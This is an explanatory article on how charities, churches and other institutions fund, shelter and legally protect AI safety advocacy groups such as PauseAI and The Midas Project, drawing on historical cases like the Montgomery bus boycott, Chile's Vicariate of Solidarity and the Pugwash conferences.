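# How Established Institutions Sponsor and Protect AI Safety Advocacy Groups

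## What is organisational sponsorship, and which AI safety groups need it?

In organisational sponsorship, an established institution gives an advocacy group something the group cannot yet supply itself. The sponsor may be a charity, university, professional society, church, trade union or company. The sponsored group is usually small and new. Unlike an organisation that only does research, it tries to change public opinion, company conduct or law. AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, has many such groups. Most of them started after 2022, and some began as little more than a chat server or a single organiser with a donation page.

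A sponsor can offer resources, legitimacy and protection. Resources are money, staff, office space and bookkeeping. In late 2024 The Midas Project, which campaigns against individual AI companies, had been operating on about $25,000 and volunteer help, and was expecting a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker funded mostly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Legitimacy is the belief of officials, press and public that a group is entitled to be heard. PauseAI, which demands a halt to the development of the most capable AI systems, gained some in February 2026, when Ondřej Kolář, a member of the European Parliament, hosted a conference with it there. Protection is help against legal or political attack. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, a watchdog in its second year, sued five AI companies on 12 November 2026 alongside two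 other groups and Public Citizen, which has brought public-interest cases since the 1970s. A company that retaliated against the Alliance would presumably have to face Public Citizen's lawyers too.

A sponsor can supply one of these without the others. A foundation can pay a group's rent anonymously, and a parliamentary host can lend its name without giving money. Advocates can also gain legitimacy from institutions that have no agreement to sponsor them. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, advises people who write to their representatives to mention that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both backed "pacing the frontier" (slowing the most advanced AI development), as evidence that the idea is not fringe.

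### What a group cannot do without legal standing

Legal personality is the legal status that lets an organisation hold money, sign contracts, employ people, sue and be sued. A group of volunteers with a shared name and website generally does not have it. In England an unincorporated association does not legally exist apart from its members, so whoever signs a contract to hire a hall owes the fee personally.

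If a group is not a legal entity, a bank will usually want registration papers before opening an account in its name. Until then, donations tend to sit in an organiser's personal account, where they are hard to tell from the organiser's own money. The group has no payroll, because there is no employer. It also cannot take out insurance, because an insurer needs a policyholder, so if a bystander sues a steward after a march, the steward pays. A foreign organiser cannot get a work visa through the group either, because a petition for an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, has to come from an employer with a US tax number.

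Foundation grants are harder still to get, because legal personality alone is not enough. A US private foundation that gives to a recipient other than a public charity generally has to investigate it beforehand, sign a written agreement with it and collect reports on how the money is spent. If the foundation skips those steps, it owes a tax of 20 per cent of the grant. Many foundations therefore prefer to give to a charity.

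Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as a server on the chat platform Discord, and about a year later, in February 2024, it became a Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI. The costs it lists for donors include the notary's fee for setting up the foundation, bookkeeping, stipends for volunteers and small grants for community projects. Firebell is at a much earlier stage. *Memo*, by the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026), proposes a group whose members would endorse a statement that AI is an emergency and then make noise about it, some of them with bells outside laboratories. In November 2026 Firebell consisted of a draft for comment, and Grace put a question mark after the words "membership group". One way for a project that young to accept a grant is fiscal sponsorship, an agreement by which a charity receives and administers money for a project that has no charitable status.

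### Charity status in different countries

American groups choose mainly between two sections of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity, so donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income and foundations can give without the extra paperwork. In exchange, the organisation can do only limited lobbying and cannot take part in election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) is a social welfare organisation, which can lobby without limit but cannot offer its donors the deduction.

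The lobbying limit is tightest for the work that grassroots groups like to do. A charity with an annual budget of $500,000 can opt for a test based on spending, which lets it spend $100,000 a year on lobbying. Only $25,000 of that may go towards urging the public to contact legislators about a bill. A campaign to fill congressional voicemail before a vote would use up some of this allowance. A general call for a treaty, with no bill or negotiation in view, usually counts as public education and does not fall under the limit.

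Some groups therefore run both forms. Humans in Control, which wants AI safeguards to become a real issue in the 2028 US election, has a charitable arm that educates the public and recruits and trains volunteers, and a separate 501(c)(4) arm. Its donation page lists only the charitable arm, the one that can offer a tax deduction. Some openly partisan groups, and especially candidates, cannot take certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, a September 2026 post on a blog with a large AI safety readership.

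Dutch law separates legal personality from tax relief more fully. A notarial deed creates a *stichting*, or foundation, which has a board but no members and can hold money and employ people from the start. For its donors to get a deduction, it must obtain a separate public-benefit designation from the tax authority.

In Britain, a charity may campaign for a change in the law to further its charitable purposes, but an organisation that exists to change the law cannot be a charity. The High Court applied this rule in *McGovern v Attorney General* when it denied charitable status to a trust set up by Amnesty International. A British group whose only aim is a pause on AI would normally form a company limited by guarantee instead, which can do nearly everything a charity can but cannot claim the tax relief.

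In China, by contrast, the obstacle is independence itself. Article 4 of the 2016 Charity Law places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Independent AI safety work has almost no money there, although the country has 539 billionaires, and ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* attributes this to such rules.

### The groups in late 2026

The broadest recent survey of the field is *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, by the organiser Vael Gates (2026). It should be read with some care because the groups wrote most of the entries, nobody independently verified the claims, and Gates founded Humans in Control and ran it until August. Gates argues that grassroots groups have been very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety, in both charitable and 501(c)(4) money, and that this scarcity makes them timid when they might act. Gates also says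 many of the views in the piece are lightly held. The budget information that individual groups have published is at least consistent with the claim that they are underfunded.

PauseAI puts its total budget since 2023 at under $600,000, which has supported a presence in more than fifteen countries. It has a small paid executive team led by Maxime Fournes, who spent about ten years in deep learning, and Meindertsma sits on its board. In mid-2026 it expected its money to last until October. It needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to carry out its plans. Its national chapters use the name under a licence that the central organisation can revoke, and the French chapter has more than a hundred paying members and its own payroll. PauseAI therefore acts as a small-scale sponsor itself, giving its chapters small grants, training and the use of its name, all on conditions.

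PauseAI US is a separate organisation, and the two had a bitter split in 2026. PauseAI US's *Donate to help pause AI* describes the group as a grassroots nonprofit that builds a movement and lobbies lawmakers. It campaigns for an international treaty but expects most of its effect to come from making milder measures easier to pass.

ControlAI, based in London, works closer to government, briefing legislators and drafting proposals for governing the most capable systems. Encode began in 2020 as a youth organisation under Sneha Revanur, who was still at school, and later co-sponsored SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The Midas Project obtained 501(c)(3) status in late 2024. At the time, it could pay only its executive director and estimated that another $30,000 would let it hire a second person. Stop AI practises civil disobedience, and its members have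 blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. It is probably the hardest of these groups for a cautious institution to sponsor.

Student groups have labour to spare but very little cash. In *We want to run AI safety events for you!* (2026), andrewxcai, Sefika and two other undergraduates offer to run retreats and workshops for other organisations. Between them, they have founded the AI safety groups at Vanderbilt and the University of California, San Diego. They charge no fee while they build a track record, but the partner must cover the event's costs.

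Some new groups are well funded. The Alliance for Secure AI opened in June 2025 as a 501(c)(3) and began a six-figure advertising campaign the same month, according to the article *Alliance for Secure AI* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Groups like that do not need another organisation to hold their funds, though they may still want allies in court.

### Where the money is

AI safety campaigners are poor, although the field has had a few rich patrons for years. Around January 2025, Benjamin Todd attributed more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety to Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI*. Good Ventures gave that money through Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks.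 Groups outside its remit have few other funders to ask. One is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but Zvi (2025), one of its recommenders, reported in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that by 2025 it had more good applicants than it could support.

Far more money is on its way. Anthropic raised over $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, and its co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. The Center for AI Safety already calls Anthropic's leadership "roughly" the sole funder of AI safety and argues that this discourages criticism. The Center had just led a public statement against Anthropic, and its description seems exaggerated because Coefficient Giving still makes grants, but dependence on Anthropic's leadership could be a problem even if there are other funders. Those funders may also be exposed to the same financial risk. In *Open questions in AI safety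 grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth also depends on AI, so a crash in AI valuations could hit most of the field's funders at once.

Protest groups may not receive much of this money. In *The Flood*, a July 2026 essay on the coming windfall, Anton Leicht counts only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington that could absorb it, and expects them to protect their positions against rivals. Coefficient Giving's new programme offers seed funding of up to $20 million, but for technical safety work and related infrastructure. Small campaign groups therefore seem to need money in a form they can receive, from funders willing to give it openly, more than they need money in general.

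### Why an institution agrees, and what it risks

Most sponsors probably take on a group because they share its mission. An organisation that already sues technology companies over consumer harm could easily take on a case about AI. Fees are another motive, since fiscal sponsors commonly keep a percentage of the money they administer, and a charity with many projects can use those fees to pay its own finance staff. Sponsors also gain influence, because they hear of plans early and get some say, formal or not, in what the group demands.

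Sponsorship can improve the reputations of both sides. The Pro-Human AI Coalition brings together more than fifty organisations, and its co-founders include Frank McCourt of Project Liberty and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Small members gain an association with well-known names, who can in turn claim a broad coalition. AI safety institutions badly want that breadth. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article published by Transformer in spring 2026, describes a field that worked behind closed doors for years and that most of the public does not recognise. This lack of recognition affected PauseAI in Brussels, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position and asked for more public support. A grassroots group offers a sponsor the prospect of that support, but turnout so far has been small. About 300 people joined PauseAI's London march in February 2026, which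 the group counts as the largest AI safety protest up to then.

An institution has to weigh these gains against the risks to its legal liability, tax status and reputation. Its liability depends on how closely it is tied to the group. If the group is legally part of the sponsor, anyone who sues over the group's conduct sues the sponsor, whereas a grant to a separate body leaves the sponsor much less exposed. Even then, lawyers may be necessary, as several nonprofits found when OpenAI subpoenaed them in 2025. Lobbying by an in-house project counts towards the charity's own lobbying limit, and the whole charity can lose its tax exemption if the project endorses a candidate.

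A sponsor's name is the hardest of these to insure. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* records that Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Then in April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Transformer, the twenty-year-old whom police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally. A sponsor could not have vetted the people on a server open to more or less anyone, but any university or church with its name on PauseAI's letterhead would have faced questions that week.

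Funders were wary well before either incident. In late 2024 The Midas Project reported feedback that some institutional funders found it hard to support because its work was so adversarial, and that they were particularly concerned about excess legal and reputational risk. Its work until then had consisted of a petition against OpenAI, a joint appeal about political deepfakes, two online platforms and a campaign to get one coding start-up to test its product for dangerous capabilities.

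## How did institutions protect earlier movements?

Institutions have protected groups in far more danger than The Midas Project. Black churches in Alabama kept a bus boycott running while the city tried to break it, and churches in Chile and East Germany sheltered people the secret police were watching. The Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, depended at first on one rich industrialist, who later became their biggest embarrassment.

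### The Montgomery bus boycott

On 1 December 1955, police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Four days later, the city's black residents began a bus boycott that lasted until 20 December 1956, according to Stanford University's *Montgomery Bus Boycott*. Local ministers and activists founded the Montgomery Improvement Association (MIA) on the first day to run the boycott. The MIA had no hall or vehicles, and it had to get about 17,000 people to work and back.

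The churches had buildings, congregations and a routine for collecting donations. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, the MIA held mass meetings twice a week for the first few months, each time in a different church. The meetings included hymns and Scripture readings, and the MIA also used them to collect money, hear committee reports and repeat its rule against violence. During the day, the churches were pickup points for a car pool with its own dispatchers.

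Many churches also owned station wagons used in the car pool. Property Insurance Coverage Law's *Martin Luther King and the Lloyds of London Rescue* quotes an account of fifteen "rolling churches" donated by supporters in the North, while other accounts give the number as 22 or say that the churches bought them. Either way, a wagon that belonged to a church was harder for the authorities to seize than one that belonged to a boycotter.

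City and state officials mostly left the churches alone and targeted the people and organizations around them. In March 1956 prosecutors put the MIA's president, the Baptist pastor Martin Luther King Jr., on trial over the boycott. Walton (1956), in *The Walking City, A History of the Montgomery Boycott*, reports that they used the MIA's financial records against him. The records showed several thousand dollars spent on rides, and the financial secretary testified to cheques made out to eight service stations for petrol. Cash from a church collection is hard to trace, but once the MIA had banked and spent the money, the state could use the accounts as evidence.

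That summer the car pool began to lose its insurance. The agents blamed the high risk of covering station wagons used as taxis, according to Walton (1957). King blamed the White Citizens' Council, a segregationist organisation, which he said had pressured the insurers. At one point they had cancelled the policies on 17 of the 22 wagons, according to *Martin Luther King, Jr. Versus the Insurance Companies*, a Reading Reality blog post that quotes him. In King's account, Lloyd's of London then insured every car. A black insurance agent reportedly arranged the cover. Church ownership did not solve the problem, since churches need insurance too. The MIA had to go abroad to find an insurer that white Montgomery could not pressure.

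On 13 November 1956 a state court banned the car pool at the city's request. The US Supreme Court ruled against bus segregation the same day, so the ban came too late to break the boycott, and people walked or found lifts for another five weeks. The churches suffered worse afterwards, when bombers hit four of them in one night in January 1957.

In *The Origins of the Civil Rights Movement* (1984), the sociologist Aldon Morris explains why churches could protect the movement when other black institutions could not. A church had a mass membership and a regular income, and its congregation paid the minister, so white employers had little hold over him. Other activists were easier to punish. Notes on Morris's book from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2014) mention a teacher named McCain who lost his job for saying that he belonged to the NAACP, the oldest national civil rights organisation.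 Alabama drove the NAACP out of the state in mid-1956, in the dispute that became *NAACP v. Alabama*, but it would have found it much harder to drive out the Baptist churches.

Morris uses another term, "movement halfway house", for an established organisation that works for social change and is partly cut off from the rest of society because of it. Such an organisation has trained activists, workshops and knowledge of earlier campaigns, but no congregation, broad support or visible platform. His main example is the Highlander Folk School in Tennessee, which Myles Horton opened in the early 1930s and where Parks attended a workshop a few months before her arrest. He also includes the Fellowship of Reconciliation, a pacifist group, and the workshops that James Lawson led in Nashville in 1960. As Chase (2019) recounts, Morris uses these examples to explain how thousands of people learned mass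 nonviolent direct action, which had been almost unknown in Southern black communities.

Halfway houses gave the movement skills but could give it little protection, and their reputations sometimes hurt it. In spring 1965, hundreds of billboards across the South displayed a photograph of King with the claim that he was at a Communist training school. According to *The Radical Civil Rights Movement*, King had to explain on national television that the photograph came from a visit to Highlander.

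Montgomery is less informative about disagreements between sponsor and group, because the same ministers led both. Disagreement arose later at the national level, where Joseph H. Jackson, the president of the National Baptist Convention, opposed the direct action that King had come to stand for, and in 1961 King's allies left to form their own denomination. A campaign can evidently have the full support of local congregations without having that of their national body.

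### Chile's Committee for Peace and the Vicariate of Solidarity

After the coup of 11 September 1973, the military government of General Augusto Pinochet detained thousands of Chileans. The junta had banned the parties of the left and the main union federation, so the families of the detained had few places to get a lawyer or information. A new human rights group would have had little chance on its own. A Chilean who took part in human rights work recalls in an interview with the Bush Center that anyone who defended human rights in those years was taken for a Marxist.

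Catholic, Protestant and Jewish leaders responded by founding the Committee of Cooperation for Peace, a relief agency for victims and their families. The encyclopedia entry *Vicariate of Solidarity* describes it as a joint venture of the different faiths. Its legal department, under José Zalaquett, took up the cases of prisoners, and its staff documented disappearances. The religious leaders gave the committee a respectability that its staff lacked. The Catholic bishops had at first given military rule their qualified support, which made it hard for the generals to claim that they had been subversives from the start.

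The sponsors did not all have to endorse everything the Committee did. When it investigated the cases of a group of missing people, Cardinal Raúl Silva Henríquez, the Archbishop of Santiago, told the press that he had no objection to its publishing the findings. A CIA report described this as implicit encouragement. It was an easy way for a sponsor to help. The cardinal did not vouch for the findings, but his remark made it harder to treat their publication as an act against the Church.

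The government lost patience in November 1975. It arrested Zalaquett and another of the Committee's lawyers, Marcos Duffau, and on 11 November Pinochet wrote to the cardinal asking him to dissolve the Committee. In the letter, which the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (1985) reproduces, Pinochet complained that "third parties" were campaigning to create the false impression that Church and government had differences. This wording gave the cardinal a chance to treat the Committee as an outsider that had abused the Church's good name, and to dissolve it without admitting that he had given in.

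Silva Henríquez dissolved the Committee on 31 December 1975, as Pinochet had asked. The next day he opened the Vicariate of Solidarity, an internal department of the Catholic Church, to continue the Committee's work. To close the Vicariate too, Pinochet would have had to demand that an archbishop abolish part of his own archdiocese, in a country where most people were Catholic. The Committee's legal position had been weaker because it was a joint body and not part of any single church. Silva Henríquez deliberately took on the Vicariate's liabilities because the government did not want to sue or raid the Church.

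The Vicariate lasted until the end of the dictatorship. According to *Old Allies, New Opponents*, the different levels of the Chilean Church worked together more closely against the regime after 1975, and more money arrived from abroad. The bishops' new unity might have happened without the Vicariate, since the same account describes it as a defensive reaction to attacks on individual bishops and on the Christian Democratic Party. The Church also could not protect everyone who worked for it. In March 1985 police officers kidnapped and murdered José Manuel Parada, who worked in the Vicariate's archive.

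The move into the Church also changed who was in charge. Protestant and Jewish leaders had helped found the Committee, but they had no comparable role in running a department of the archdiocese. The staff now answered to a cardinal who had already closed one organisation when he judged that he had to. He kept the work going, but a different archbishop might have ended it, and the staff would have had no independent body to fall back on.

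### The Environmental Library in East Berlin

East German dissidents in the 1980s could find writers more easily than a printing machine. The state controlled publishing and meeting places, and an opposition group could not simply register and rent an office. The Protestant churches were the main exception. They managed their own premises and held a state printing permit that let them publish without prior censorship, as the archivists explain in the Stasi-Mediathek's *Schreiben des Minister Mielke an die Leiter der Diensteinheiten zur Aktion „Falle“*, which reproduces a letter by the minister in charge of the Stasi, the secret police.

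On 2 September 1986, the Umwelt-Bibliothek, or Environmental Library, opened in the basement of the Zion Church in East Berlin. Its founders, who included Wolfgang Rüddenklau, Carlo Jordan and Christian Halbrock, modeled it on Poland's underground "Flying University". According to German History in Documents and Images, the pastor, Hans Simon, let them use the space. The library had two rooms of underground literature and West German material, according to Orte der Einheit, and members of peace and human rights groups came from all over the country to use them. The library's members also printed a journal, the *Umweltblätter*, on rickety machines.

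Church protection covered only some of what dissidents printed. The *Umweltblätter* counted as a church newsletter, so the state had to tolerate it, but the opposition magazine *grenzfall* had no such status and was illegal. Late on 24 November 1987, Stasi officers and a state prosecutor forced their way into the library, expecting to find *grenzfall* on the press. *The Battle of Zion*, an online history of the episode, reports that they found the staff printing the *Umweltblätter* instead. The officers had no evidence of a crime, but they arrested everyone present and took the machines.

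German History in Documents and Images puts the number arrested that night at seven. Church sources told the Los Angeles Times that the total had reached 22 by the weekend (*E. Germans Free Last 2 From Raid*). The opposition issued a protest letter by the next morning and got the news to Western reporters, while members held a round-the-clock vigil in the Zion Church. On Saturday the authorities released the last two prisoners, Rüddenklau and Bert Schlegel, but both said they had been told to expect charges that could bring five years in prison. The Stasi had wanted to stop critical views from spreading, but the raid made the basement library known in both Germanies.

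It is hard to say how much of this was the Church's doing. Without the church permit, the officers could have brought charges over whichever paper they found. But the permit did not keep them out of the building, and publicity probably did more to bring about the release. Timing may have played a part too. Western observers quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *East Germany* (1987) noticed that the raid came just after the superpowers had concluded an arms control agreement in Geneva, and suspected that the East German government had waited so as not to spoil it. If so, the government was worried about its image abroad, which would have made it easier to embarrass. The Stasi kept watching the other church groups and pressed for action against them.

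The Church had reason to be nervous about the groups in its basements. Its leaders had had a working understanding with the state since a meeting with Erich Honecker, the East German leader, in March 1978, and the groups put that at risk. In December 1987 the Stasi, the secret police, noted that some church officials disapproved of opposition work under the Church's roof because it strained relations with the state, according to a summary in the Stasi-Mediathek. The Stasi had an interest in finding and exaggerating such splits, so its notes are not very good evidence of how widespread the disapproval was. Still, the complaint is plausible. The Church needed the state's consent to keep its permit and premises, and every parish depended on them, so a pastor like Simon, who could offer a room on his own authority, could put other parishes at risk by doing so.

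### The Pugwash conferences

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, signed by Albert Einstein and others, that called on scientists from East and West to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. There was no money for such a meeting, so Russell's group wrote to rich people in several countries, and received small contributions and refusals. Two tycoons offered to pay, but each wanted to choose the place. The Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis wanted Monte Carlo. Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland industrialist with interests in coal, steel and railways, wanted Pugwash, the village in Nova Scotia where he was born.

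Russell's circle turned both men down and planned a conference in New Delhi. When the Suez crisis of 1956 disrupted travel, they went back to Eaton but insisted that he keep the conference strictly separate from his other activities. That condition quickly broke down, as Sachse (2020) describes in *Patronage Impossible*.

Eaton was the sole funder of the first two Pugwash conferences, in July 1957 and March 1958. His staff mattered nearly as much as his money. His assistant Betty Royon and her staff worked through the night to give participants a record of each day's proceedings by the next morning, and at the second conference they processed almost 1,000 pages. They later sent a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists worldwide, which no other office available to Pugwash could have done. In July 1959 the scientists held a smaller conference near Vienna without Eaton's money or staff. Joseph Rotblat,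 the physicist who did most of the organising, thought it was less effective than the earlier ones and blamed the way it was organised. The following month the scientists returned to Nova Scotia, with Royon in charge of the paperwork.

Eaton could not protect Pugwash from American investigators. In a television interview in May 1958, he said that surveillance in the United States went further than Hitler's Gestapo had. The chairman of the House Committee on Un-American Activities announced a subpoena, and Eaton, who was eager to testify, travelled to Washington to argue in person. The subpoena never came, and most of the press took his side. The scientists were in a weaker position than Eaton, who was a millionaire with his own press office. According to Sachse, the committee, the FBI and the CIA monitored participants and passed false information about them to politicians and journalists,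 including a claim that the Austrian physicist Hans Thirring was a Soviet agent.

Eaton made this worse by refusing to stay in the background. He held his own retreats in the village under the Pugwash name and seldom distinguished them from the scientists' meetings. He visited the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Moscow, wrote for *Pravda*, and in 1960 accepted the Lenin Peace Prize at a ceremony in Pugwash before about 5,000 people. The American members of Pugwash's steering committee feared that they looked like his puppets.

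Eaton and the scientists also wanted different things from the conferences. Eaton believed in publicity and in unconditional talks with the Soviet Union. Eugene Rabinowitch, the biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had come to see Pugwash chiefly as a discreet channel between governments, which could work only if officials in Washington trusted it. Most of the Soviet scientists preferred large public meetings, and the Soviet committee member Aleksandr Topchiev thought that a competent press officer could deal with Eaton. But a channel to Washington needed Americans whom officials there would listen to, and Eaton frightened those people off.

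The committee spent much of a three-day meeting in June 1960 discussing how to loosen its ties to Eaton. It decided to replace Royon but feared an open break with Eaton, who had friends in the press and in government. In September, after a news agency quoted Eaton on the plans of "his" scientists' conference, the three Americans wrote to the *Bulletin* that he had neither initiated the conferences nor had any say in their content, and that he would not be allowed to support another. He could still come as a guest. The committee also discussed alternatives to the name "Pugwash" for years but never replaced it.

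It is hard to argue that they were wrong to break with him. The next conference, in Moscow in November 1960, included two men who would soon advise President Kennedy, Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow. Sachse says the contacts made there and at later meetings contributed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. She also cites the historian Paul Rubinson, who argues that scientists on both sides, some of them at Pugwash, helped preserve the logic of deterrence and so made a complete test ban impossible. Access to governments may therefore have had drawbacks too.

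The money was harder to replace. Pugwash had looked for other funders as early as 1958, when the Austrian authorities paid for a conference in Kitzbühel and Vienna. Even then, the appeal for the Americans' air fares raised only $24,000 from about a dozen donors, and $10,000 of that came from Eaton. The Ford Foundation refused a grant shortly before the break, partly because Pugwash seemed too political. It began giving substantial support in 1965 and 1966, at one point about $20,000 a year.

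In between, the American branch was nearly always broke. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, quotes figures showing that the branch's leaders thought they needed $50,000 in 1963, or roughly $410,000 in 2019 money, and that in most years they had about half of what they needed. They ended 1964 with $500 left out of an income of $21,000, and in October 1965 they were $9,000 short of their coming bills. Karnofsky, who in 2019 ran what is now Coefficient Giving, saw Pugwash as an apparent case of philanthropy reducing a global risk at very low cost. He acknowledged that he was relying on a literature review and had not examined a detailed case for its impact. The figures also suggest that other donors were slow to take Eaton's place, even though they had five years to do so and the sum needed would have paid only a few salaries.

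### How far the comparison with AI safety goes

In the three church cases, the group put whatever the authorities were most likely to attack in the sponsor's name. The MIA's supporters did this with cars, Silva Henríquez with a legal aid office, and the East Berlin dissidents with a newsletter. This gave the groups only partial protection. The authorities had to either confront a church or find an easier target, and they usually found one, such as an insurance agent or an individual lawyer. Eaton was rich enough to ignore a congressional committee himself, but he had no comparable way to protect a physicist who had a career to lose.

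Historians also remember these cases because the protection held, at least for a while. If a pastor refused a room to a dissident group in 1986, probably neither the refusal nor the group appears in any archive. The four cases can therefore show how protection works, but not how often it succeeds. Statistical research on patrons is better suited to that question because it covers many organisations.

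Most of what the East German and Chilean churches provided has no use in a democracy. PauseAI can print leaflets and ControlAI can rent an office in London without a church's permission or help. An American AI safety group is also more likely to face a company's subpoena than a police raid, and a company has less reason than Pinochet did to fear a conflict with the Catholic Church. A sponsor's lawyers are therefore probably more useful to such a group than its religious standing.

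The Montgomery bus boycott is a closer parallel to AI safety advocacy, although most of the city's black residents could not vote and had little reason to trust the local courts. The boycott's opponents used methods still available in any democracy, including a lawsuit, an examination of the accounts and private conversations with insurers. A campaign that blocks office doors could lose its insurance in the same way, whether or not a church supports it.

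The bigger difference is that the members of the Montgomery churches that backed the MIA were themselves boycotting the buses. Some of them walked as far as eight miles to work, according to the National Park Service's *Montgomery Bus Boycott*. Their churches were backing them over an insult they had lived with every day. A church or union that sponsors an AI safety group today has to persuade its members to care about a harm that most of them have not felt. About 500 people waited in and around a small courthouse for King's trial in March 1956, more than joined PauseAI's march seventy years later in London, a city many times the size of Montgomery.

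Many of the institutions closest to AI safety campaigners look more like Morris's halfway houses. The research institutes and training programmes have expertise and experienced staff, but they have no equivalent of a church's congregation, and outsiders tend to see them as part of the same small community as the campaigners. They can teach a new group a great deal, but their public backing will not reassure a politician who already distrusts the field.

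Like AI safety groups now, Pugwash relied on one patron to pay for most of its work, and few others were willing to step in. Its members could look for money elsewhere without asking where it came from, since neither Eaton's railways nor the Ford Foundation's endowment depended on the arms race continuing. AI safety groups that leave one major funder may find that the next one also owes much of its fortune to AI.

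## Does outside backing change what a movement does?

Sociologists have argued about patrons like Cyrus Eaton since the 1970s. Some think movements grow mainly when outsiders give them money, staff and facilities. Others think outside support tames protest and eventually weakens it. The classic statements of both views appeared in 1977 and drew on some of the same American movements.

### Two theories of outside support

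McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, objected to explaining movements by how aggrieved people were. Several studies had found little connection between deprivation and protest. They were willing to assume that every society has enough discontent to support a movement, and asked who pays to organise it. One of their examples is Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans. The elderly joined groups to lobby for it only after the legislation had reached Congress, and a lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, did the organising.

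In this theory, "conscience constituents" are people who give to a cause without standing to benefit directly, such as the northern white liberals who supported the southern civil rights movement. The theory predicts that more organisations will form as conscience constituents get richer, even if the intended beneficiaries stay poor.

McCarthy and Zald did not think this money was reliable. Conscience constituents have other causes and may leave for one of them. Donors who never meet other supporters treat a gift much like any minor purchase, so their giving varies with the time of year and their bank balance. A group that mixes conscience constituents and beneficiaries in its local chapters can expect conflict, but a group made up entirely of conscience constituents will struggle to say whom it speaks for. AI safety fits these categories awkwardly because a catastrophe would harm everyone,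 which technically makes every donor a beneficiary. But someone who gives to PauseAI is probably closer to a conscience constituent, because the benefit is uncertain and the rest of the world would share it.

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward took the opposite view of organisation in *Poor People's Movements* (1977). They studied unemployed and industrial workers in the Depression, the civil rights movement and the welfare rights movement of the 1960s. They argued that poor people have little to bargain with except disruption, such as strikes, sit-ins and riots. Periods of mass unrest are short, and organisers waste them by recruiting dues-paying members and holding conventions. Elites encourage this with grants, meetings and appointments, because they find an organisation with an office easier to deal with than a crowd. Elites lose interest once the unrest ends, and the organisation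 withers. Piven and Cloward had advised the National Welfare Rights Organization early on, so they were partly criticising a campaign they had helped to start.

Both theories could be right, because they explain different things. McCarthy and Zald mostly predict how many organisations a movement will have and how much they will do, while Piven and Cloward focus on what kind of action people take and what they win by it. For example, a grant could double a group's staff and also lead it to stop holding sit-ins.

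### How many groups start with a patron?

In 1980 and 1981 the political scientist Jack Walker sent questionnaires to 913 American associations that were open to members and interested in national policy, and he received 564 usable replies. Earlier research had focused on how leaders attract and keep members. *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (Walker, 1983) concluded that a group's founding and survival depended even more on raising money from outside its membership.

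The sample came from a directory of groups in Washington, so it left out any that failed before they could be listed. This makes it hard to know whether patrons kept the groups alive or chose ones that would have lasted anyway.

Two surveys of founders give patrons a smaller role than Walker does. *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization* rejects any strong version of his argument, finding that many public interest groups formed at a patron's urging but most began with an independent founder. *Toward an Explanation of Public Interest Group Formation and Proliferation* (1996), which used answers from 60 founders, lists patrons as one reason such groups multiplied, along with low start-up costs, rising affluence and education, and rapid social change. Founders may well exaggerate their own importance, and Walker could still be right about the money, since someone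 can have the idea for a group and find a patron a few months later.

Money also does not guarantee success. From 1959 to 1966, two organisations tried to unionise California's farm workers. The AFL-CIO's organisation had more resources but failed, while Cesar Chavez's United Farm Workers succeeded. According to *Soc 924*, a sociologist's annotated reading list from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Marshall Ganz attributes this to better strategy, which he traces to leaders with better information and stronger motivation. Ganz was not a neutral observer, since he had been an organiser for Chavez, but the result is still hard to explain with a theory that puts resources first.

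### Which came first, the protest or the money?

In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested whether foundations had created the civil rights movement by checking whether their grants came before the protests. They extended a series of data on black protest compiled by the sociologist Doug McAdam and compared it with the record of elite funding. Most of the money went to moderate organisations, and it did not pay for the insurgency.

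Jenkins later studied foundation grants to social movements from 1953 to 1990 with Abigail Halcli. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* quotes their finding that foundation support was "overwhelmingly reactive to indigenous protest activism". The same article mentions that two foundations began paying for voter education projects at the Highlander school in 1953, two years before Rosa Parks's workshop there. Those grants were part of the movement's preparation, although the funders could not have known that a bus boycott was coming.

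Public money seems to have followed protest too. Jacobin's *How Local Civil Rights Protests Produced an Increase in War on Poverty Spending* (2020) reports on research by three social scientists, who found that counties with civil rights activity received almost 50 per cent more money from President Johnson's anti-poverty programmes than counties without it, and that funding rose with the level of activity. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, takes this as proof that protest works. Protest probably explains part of the difference, but a county with an active movement would also have had more people who knew how to apply for a federal grant.

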